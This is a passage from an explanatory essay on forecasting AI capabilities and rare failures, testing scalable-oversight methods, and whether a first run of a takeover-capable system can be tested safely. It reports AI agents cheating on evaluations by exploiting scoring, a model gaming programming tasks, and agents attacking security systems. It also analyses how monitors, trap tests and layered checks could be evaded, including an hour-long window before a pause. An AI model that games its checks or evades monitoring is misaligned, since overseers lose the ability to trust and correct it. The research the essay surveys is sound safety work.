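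They tested the method on four tasks, using snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters to forecast the thresholds for models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then repeated the fit without the strongest snapshots to find out how early they could have made the forecasts, and the results varied by task.

| Task | Compute needed to show the ability, relative to the largest run in the fit |
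|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are short distances, and the standard for success was generous. By Kaplan's exponent, an error of 0.1 at a loss near 2 equals a nearly threefold difference in compute, which is almost the full range of the best forecasts. The actual errors were often much smaller than 0.1. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecast of an ability in GPT-4, which was based on models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Those smaller models already had the ability to some extent, which makes forecasting far easier.

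Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a task that no available model could do. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, almost always failed the hard programming problems in a test called APPS, even with 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning models of three sizes, the researchers forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because Meta had not trained a larger Llama 2.

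Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out something a model has already learned, or speed up a change that further general training would eventually have caused. Snell and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for work that combines many skills, such as a long project on a computer, because examples of one narrow task may not teach the combination.

Another approach looks for very rare successes in small models. In a single try, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts looks the same as one that never solves it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method by Hu and colleagues that measures these small success rates and uses them to predict how often a larger model will solve each problem.

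### Forecasting rare failures from a sample

Small probabilities also matter for failures in a model that already exists. Suppose one query in 100,000 makes a model give dangerous instructions. A test with 1,000 queries will miss the problem 99% of the time, but a service that answers a million queries a day will get about ten that trigger it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk from a test in which nothing has gone wrong.

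The tester first collects perhaps 1,000 queries from the same source as those the model will receive in use. For each query, the tester estimates the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many answers and count how many show it. If the tester is looking for one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's word probabilities, even if it is one in a million.

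Next, the tester converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions this plot is approximately a straight line at the highest scores. The tester fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed. Converting that score back to a probability gives the probability to expect from the worst of 100,000 queries.

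The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives the worst of 100 queries a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by the same factor.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query elicits the behaviour |
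|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The tester can also use the line to estimate how many queries will exceed some level of risk, or the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment goes wrong. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

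Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from the AI company Anthropic, where most of them worked. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

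Some forecasts missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

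Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, although it could give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, sampling full answers and checking them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The same study also tested whether a developer's standing instructions, such as a request to act as a medical assistant, could lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. The model chose between two actions in invented scenarios, and forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad action across instructions were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the sample had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a warning. A model may also choose differently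 in a two-option question than when it can act freely.

The method assumes that the sample already reaches the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. This assumption can fail if a distinct kind of query causes the behaviour. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a rare language and elicits the behaviour half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the ten highest scores among the other queries would not show that they exist. Even without such a group, a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the sample.

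The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones. People who want dangerous information change their wording when a request fails, and customers find new uses for a model, so queries may become riskier over time. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using recent queries. They checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, because measuring the true risk over billions of queries would cost too much. A developer who uses 1,000 queries to forecast the risk over a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million.

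The forecast also applies only to the model the tester sampled, because it extrapolates from few queries to many, not from small models to large ones. To predict how a larger model will behave, a tester would need to measure elicitation probabilities in models of several sizes and check whether they change with size in a regular way. Inverse scaling is a reason for caution, because a failure can become more common as models improve in other ways.

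## How are methods for supervising stronger AI tested before that AI exists?

Jones and colleagues could count dangerous answers because they knew what a dangerous answer looked like. People supervising a system more capable than themselves may not be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Methods meant to help them are called *scalable oversight*. Until systems that capable exist, researchers test these methods with stand-ins, like the grandmaster in the chess federation's trial.

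Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked from the argument that trials with stand-ins are informative because researchers can often specify an oversight method before they can build every part of it. They specify it as a training procedure, including what each part does and what earns a reward. They can then replace each missing part with a person, ordinary software, or a current model working on an easier task. One method trains a model against an adversary that looks for inputs that make it misbehave, while an overseer judges its answers. Redwood used this method to try to train a model that continues stories never to describe an injury. Redwood staff acted as the adversary, and the people who labelled the training data acted as the overseer.

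If such a trial fails even with people standing in for the missing machines, the method may have a fault that better machines would not fix. But the failure can also come from the people, because a tired labeller makes mistakes that a trained overseer might not. If the trial succeeds, the researchers have learned how to build the parts they didn't replace, but they still don't know whether a machine could do the people's work. They therefore have to work out whether each result came from the method or from the stand-in.

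### People in place of machines

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an oversight method called *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning. Proponents hope that honest arguments will win, because an opponent can expose a lie.

Suppose someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first system is good at predicting which arguments win but has no better objection, the person has some reason to think that other objections to Bali would also fail.

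Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed testing debate as a way to supervise AI by having people play both debaters, because language models could not yet argue well enough. One debater lies and the other tells the truth. The experimenters know the right answer, but the judge doesn't. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the debate must be too short for either side to write out a complete proof. The judge also needs to be able to check a few facts, because a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not help the judge decide how it landed.

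In one informal trial, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by getting the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions. In a picture of a million pixels, halving the disputed region 20 times leaves about one pixel. But the result may not carry over to AI. A judge could ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a lying person but might be easy for a machine.

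Another informal trial may have made debate look less promising than it is. Two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert, who didn't know this, never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout. If they had tried only the first format, they might have rejected debate because of a fault that was easy to fix.

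Experts may also be poor liars, since most have practised only telling the truth. Irving and Askell therefore want to know whether the *winning* strategy is honest. To find out, experimenters need debaters who have practised against each other, and even then someone may later find a better way to lie.

In a larger experiment in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported another in 2024, in which human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between language models, compared with 60% without a debate. Because the debaters in both experiments could show the judge genuine quotations from the story, the results support debate mainly for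 disputes that a judge can settle with a few checkable facts.

### Non-experts supervising a model that experts can check

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a test now called *sandwiching*. It uses a model that knows more than non-experts but less than experts, such as one that gives better medical advice than a layperson but worse than a doctor. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without help from the experts, who then grade the results. The non-experts stand in for future people supervising a model that nobody can check.

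Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. Participants answered exam questions, and questions about long passages they had little time to read, while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. They did better together than either the participants or the model did alone, but not as well as experts.

This may not carry over to much harder subjects. In a 2025 essay on using AI for alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Physicists might have just as much trouble judging string theory done at a superhuman level. He suggests a more demanding trial, in which developers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the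 model to reproduce them.

Sandwiching also gives experimenters an advantage they would lose in the real case. When a method leads the non-experts to wrong answers, the experts notice, and the experimenters can drop the method. If nobody knew the answers, a failing method might look the same as a successful one.

### A weak model supervising a stronger one

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a weak AI model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. The experimenters fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. They then fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, including its mistakes. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

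The result is the *performance gap recovered*, (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher). The ceiling is the score of the copy with perfect supervision. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student recovers (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half of the gap.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a teacher model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. It recovered considerably more when they also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, which made it more likely to disagree with the teacher. But plain fine-tuning, without this reward, recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

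"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that its experiment, which trained GPT-4 on a small model's answers, may be easier than the real problem. A very capable model would probably be good at predicting human mistakes, so if it trains on people's answers, it may learn to reproduce their mistakes. GPT-4 may find a small model's mistakes harder to copy. GPT-4's original training text also contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well, so the small model may only have had to bring out what GPT-4 had already learned from people. No such examples exist for abilities that no person has.

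In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later tested whether better training methods could close the gap. They again had the models predict which chatbot answers people prefer, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

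The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for programs. The researchers tried a third method, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

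The agents also cheated. On the mathematics tests, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the teacher. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this to pick out lucky random starting points, which can raise a score without improving the method. The results on other tasks and on the larger model are therefore better evidence than the 97%.

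### How the chance of success changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker model successfully oversees a stronger one as the gap between them changes. They used Elo ratings, the system for predicting results in chess. An overseer rated G should beat an opponent rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so an overseer rated 400 points lower should win about 9% of the time.

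The researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In the debate game, the overseer judges between two debaters. In the code game, the overseer inspects a program for a backdoor, a hidden malicious function. In the wargame, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates. The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

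On most sets of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but gained no advantage as debaters. In the code game, the attackers' rating rose faster with general ability than the overseers' did, because more capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often, although the working backdoors were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is more likely to succeed if it is smaller, but every step has to succeed. The table gives the chance that they all do if the final system is rated 400 points above the first overseer and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ratings. In the last column, a model's rating as overseer is 400 points higher than its rating as opponent.

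| Number of steps | No advantage for the overseer | 400-point advantage for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Extra steps therefore help only if the game favours the overseer. The researchers used the ratings from their experiments and the best number of steps to estimate the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points. Their estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the wargame. The debate figure is hardly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The estimates generally fall further at larger gaps.

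These figures are less reliable for real oversight than for the games. The models were told to deceive, and a model that training has made deceptive may behave differently. Acting out an escape in a story is also much easier than escaping. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although one compromised overseer could weaken all the later steps. It also assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, which is the same weakness as in a long extrapolation of loss.

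### What the proofs about debate establish

Mathematical proofs can cover AI systems more capable than any that exist. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018 that a judge with little computing power can settle very complex problems by watching a debate between two systems with unlimited computing power. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation of a billion steps. One debater claims to have done it correctly, and the other says which half contains a mistake. They keep halving the disputed part, and after 30 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

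In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which had come up in debates between people. It arises because no real system has unlimited computing power. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't find out which, so it can't expose the lie. More capable debaters would have the same difficulty with larger numbers, so the people standing in for AI had revealed a fault in the method itself.

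A version of debate published in 2024 avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that means explaining how every piece of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter procedure. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward if the next round's probabilities, or a person's judgment in the last round, show that it was right.

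Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, so the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover repeats this, the error falls to about 1 point. An honest prover does better against an estimator that denies true claims, because the estimator must eventually contradict its own earlier probabilities or the human judge. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

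The theorem shows that if an argument is *stable*, an honest prover that can answer every part of it correctly earns at least a certain expected reward against any estimator. It also shows that for every prover, there is an estimator, using only moderately more computing power, that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Under these assumptions, a prover that has learned to maximize its reward must answer nearly all questions correctly.

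An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To change the majority, a critic has to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, and this gives a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 steps is far less stable, with a ρ of 100, because one wrong step ruins it. The debate procedure rejects a true claim if it has no stable argument, which makes debate less useful but doesn't let a false claim through.

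The constants affect whether the training would be practical. Honesty's advantage shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level of the argument. If ρ is 4 and the argument has ten levels, trainers might need around a million (4¹⁰) debates to get a useful signal. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 64 when q is 2 and about a billion when q is 10.

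The proof also doesn't show that training would find the right estimator. It shows that one exists by constructing it with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run that procedure on a hard problem. The guarantee is an average over questions from a particular source, so a prover could be right about almost all of them and wrong about a few that matter most.

Even the theorem had an error in an earlier version, caused by the way that version defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error through the kind of checking that De Millo and colleagues described.

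Experimenters can check some of the assumptions now. They can ask judges small questions with known answers to see how reliable the final judgments are. They can estimate ρ for a type of argument by overturning some of its parts and seeing how often the conclusion changes. They can also train current models with the procedure and watch the prover's average reward, which should stay below a known threshold if training has failed. But they can't check whether a future prover will be able to answer every part of its own arguments, or whether people will correctly judge the questions it ends on. If people make the same mistake every time on some kind of question, a prover can win more often by steering debates towards questions of that kind.

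### Research that nobody can test or prove

Developers also hope that AI systems will do more of the research on oversight, and somebody will have to judge the results. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a physics textbook by following its arguments or by considering the professors who wrote it and the reviewers who checked it. Most judgments combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented so much detail. The same alibi would be weak evidence if it came from a far more capable AI system, which could easily invent it.

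Researchers can judge how a system produces its work by studying how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can check physics problems of the first and second levels of difficulty but not the third. Researchers can train a system on first-level problems and test it on second-level ones. Success is some evidence that a system trained on problems people can check will also do well at the third level. The inference fails if the system deliberately behaves well only where people can check it. It is also subject to the extrapolator's circle, since nobody can check whether the third level differs in some important way.

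Carlsmith expects research to be easiest to judge when it aims to improve a number, such as a model's loss. Work in the ordinary sciences is harder to judge, but people can test its predictions or check its mathematics, and they have judged it fairly well so far. He is most worried about *conceptual* research, which people have to evaluate before any experiment or formal proof can settle it. His main examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, and experts in such fields often disagree for a very long time. In alignment, conceptual research includes work on what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet.

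Alignment research can be easier to automate when its goal is to improve a measurable score. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude trained other models to do better on public tests of failures such as deception and flattery. But the company also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and a better score shows only that a model does better on the failures people have thought to measure.

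Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to develop ways of judging the rest. Trials of these methods would again use something people can check as a stand-in for something they can't. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether an oversight method helps those people catch the mistakes. They could also test forecasting methods on events that happened after a model's training data ends, or build a simulated society and try to predict what happens in it.

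He thinks this could make conceptual research much easier to judge, but he doesn't expect it to remove the need for such judgment. Before developers rely on an AI system to do alignment research, they need a *safety case*, an argument that the system is safe enough for that use. They may have experiments and proofs for parts of it, but somebody still has to decide whether the stand-ins resembled the real system closely enough, and no experiment can settle that in advance.

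## What if the first full-scale run cannot safely serve as the test?

When a method fails at its target scale, developers usually lose some money, work out what went wrong and try again. Developers who had followed Kaplan's advice on model size, for example, could correct the proportions in their next models. Engineers call this cycle of building, testing and repairing *iterative design*. It can succeed even when nobody knows beforehand which version will work.

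Some alignment researchers argue that people can't count on this cycle for AI systems capable enough to take control from them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish the time before any AI system could defeat humanity if it tried from the time after one could. Researchers have to develop methods in the first period that will work in the second.

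### The argument from a single attempt

The argument starts from the premise that, until an AI system exists that could take over, researchers can learn only from systems that could not. This is true by definition.

It also assumes that systems on the two sides of the line differ in ways that affect whether a method works. Suppose a bank tests a new cashier by leaving an extra £100 in the till on 50 evenings, and the cashier reports it every time. This rules out a careless thief. But a patient thief, waiting for a night alone with an open vault and no cameras, would also report it every time. Since an honest cashier and a patient thief would produce the same 50 reports, by Bayes' theorem the reports give the bank no reason to favour either explanation.

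An agent may behave well when it is weak and badly when it is more capable, even if it never deceives anyone. An agent whose only goal is reward will do useful work as long as that is the best way to get it. A far more capable agent with the same goal might seize the channel that delivers the reward, as AIXI would, because it has options the weaker agent lacked. The weaker agent's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how the stronger one will behave.

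The remaining premise is that a failure may be irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can no longer reach once it has left. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought propellant had probably leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight and then burst a pipe. They also criticized the project for relying too heavily on equipment and procedures that had worked on satellites near Earth. NASA could build another probe, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody would be left to try again after a failure with a sufficiently capable AI system.

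If all three premises hold, no earlier test can settle whether a method works on a system that could take over. The first full-scale run would settle it, but if the method fails, nobody may be able to act on the result.

Theory and experiment both have to extrapolate to very capable systems. Theorists model these systems using what they know about people, existing programs and mathematics, none of which includes such a system. Newton's law of gravity predicted the motions of the planets extremely well, but Mercury's orbit turned slightly more than the law predicted. Astronomers looked for an undiscovered planet to explain the difference, but explaining it required a new theory, Einstein's general relativity. A theory of alignment could have a similar fault that shows only under conditions nobody has observed. Theory and experiment can still each reduce the uncertainty and help find mistakes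 in the other.

The argument is about what people can know, and it doesn't by itself imply that failure is likely. Viking 1, the first American spacecraft to attempt a landing on Mars, succeeded. To predict disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that training is very unlikely to give a system the goals its developers intended. Someone who rejects that claim can accept all three premises and still expect the first attempt to work.

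In "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails" (2022), John Wentworth (cited earlier as johnswentworth) argues that if people can find and fix alignment problems as they arise, they will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where this cycle breaks down. It could break down if capabilities jump suddenly, a system deceives its developers, or nobody notices a problem. But developers partly determine whether the cycle works by choosing how far each system goes beyond the last and how much freedom to give it.

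### Small steps

Developers might never have to jump from weak systems to very capable ones. If capability grows gradually, they can test each model to learn about the next. Smaller steps should help because forecasts of loss become less reliable the further they extrapolate, and forecasts of behaviour probably do too.

Even if each step is small, one of them produces the first system that could take over. Whether earlier steps give a warning depends on how a misaligned system would behave. Suppose a takeover attempt's chance of success rises over four generations from 1% to 10%, then 50%, then 90%. A system willing to gamble on any chance would try in the first generation and fail 99 times out of 100, which would give its developers a clear warning. A system that waited for a 90% chance would give no such warning in the first three generations.

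Developers also need a way to measure how large a step is. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to base these thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of about 6.7.

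Perplexity is as unreliable a guide to abilities as loss is. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore take a large step that looks small on this measure.

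Small steps also take time, because somebody has to study each model before building the next. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, and that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It also wants limits on how far AI systems exceed people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Under such limits, developers would delay some steps until safeguards improved.

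### Keeping failures small and visible

A failure need not be irreversible if developers can notice it quickly and keep the damage small. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking an OpenAI test of hacking skills. OpenAI then used the test's hardest tasks to build traps that reveal whether a model attacks the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of trials and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

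This is iterative design working much as its supporters hope. But GPT-6 Astra may have learned to respect the limits of its task, or it may have recognized the traps. Even if it didn't recognize them, 100 trials without an attempt would be compatible with a true attempt rate of up to about 3%. The traps also test for a failure that OpenAI already knew about.

Training a model at full size doesn't require giving it full access to the world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before a model advances. During training, the most capable models have no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This approach is a good answer to the premise about irreversibility, because the danger arises when a capable system gets a real opportunity to do harm, and developers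 can delay that until long after training begins.

A test becomes less informative as developers make it safer. A bank can risk £100 to test a cashier's honesty, but it can't leave the vault open to find out whether the cashier is waiting for a chance to steal more. It could build a fake vault, but that would work only if the cashier believed it was real. Similarly, a safe test of whether an AI system would take over needs a false opportunity that the system mistakes for a real one, and more capable systems will probably be better at telling the difference.

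Failures also have to unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour before being paused. That might be soon enough to stop an agent that needs a day to do serious damage, but some other barrier would have to stop one that needs only ten minutes.

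Monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and it wants developers to address this before they pass the first of its proposed thresholds.

### Many checks instead of certainty

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. It proposes using many different checks to catch misaligned models, as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Developers would inspect a model's internal workings, try to provoke it into misbehaving and question it outside its usual role as an assistant. If a check gave a warning, they would look for the cause in the training data and logs, rewind the last stage of training as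 far as necessary and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

Anthropic had already used a modest version of this cycle. It tested partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7, found that they were cheating on programming tasks, and changed the training, which partly fixed the problem.

Passing many checks is convincing only if the checks catch different faults, as with several small tests of a method. Suppose each of six checks misses 30% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, all six miss a given misaligned model with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Suppose instead that 20% of misaligned models can recognize and pass every check, and that each check independently misses 12.5% of the others. Each check still misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the chance that all six miss a misaligned model is about 20%, nearly 300 times as high.

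Repeating the cycle can also select for models that evade the checks, just as trying many versions of a bad method can produce one that passes a small test. Suppose each training attempt is independent, aligned models always pass, misaligned ones pass 1% of the time, and developers retrain until a model passes. The chance that the passing model is misaligned then depends on how often training produces an aligned one.

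| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Probability that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |

A long series of failures is therefore a reason to doubt the model that finally passes. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because developers change the training in response to the checks, which may remove the underlying fault or only the signs of it. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all the proposed checks could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could lead to failure. By the arithmetic above, thousands of attempts would be reassuring only if the checks missed far fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand.

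Anthropic also proposes having researchers who know all the checks build a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. If they succeed, the checks need improvement. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that the checks work, because they have tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

Anthropic intends this approach for systems about as capable as human experts. It expects that systems far better than people at reasoning would be harder to align with existing methods and might get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. It hopes that by then aligned systems of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety research. So the proposal is meant to get developers safely to a point where they have better tools for the step that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't refute their argument.

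### A safety case written before the run

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system, which normally already exists when the argument is made. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applied the idea to development, which includes training. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores from a grader.

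OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. An aircraft maker's safety case can include results from test flights, but a safety case written before a run has to rest on other evidence because the model doesn't exist yet.

One source of evidence is smaller runs and existing models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training to gather evidence of alignment and check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. A developer still has to extrapolate from the smaller runs to the larger one.

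Developers can inspect the training tasks without extrapolating in this way. Suppose a model can pass 2% of its programming tasks by altering the program that checks its answers. Training will reward a model of any size for doing this, but the developer can repair those tasks before the run starts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends having both agents and people review the tasks. It also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

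A safety case can also rest on the developer's ability to contain a failure. OpenAI's guidelines call for testing the isolated training environment with *checkpoints*, versions of the model saved during a run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Together, these measures support the claim that developers would notice and stop a misaligned model before it did serious harm, which is easier to defend in advance than the claim that the run won't produce one.

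The claim is still hard to establish for a whole run, because a barrier that contains today's model may not contain the one that exists a month later. A developer could instead divide the run into short stretches, write a case for each one, test the barriers with the newest checkpoint and then decide whether to continue. A patient system might still give no warning.

Someone also has to judge the case. OpenAI's guidelines give several senior leaders a veto over a run, but they all work for the company that wants to complete it. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

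*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists four claims that another evaluator, Apollo Research, will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim matters most, because if subversive reasoning were undetectable, seeing no subversion in tests and internal use would mean little.

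### What each side would expect to see

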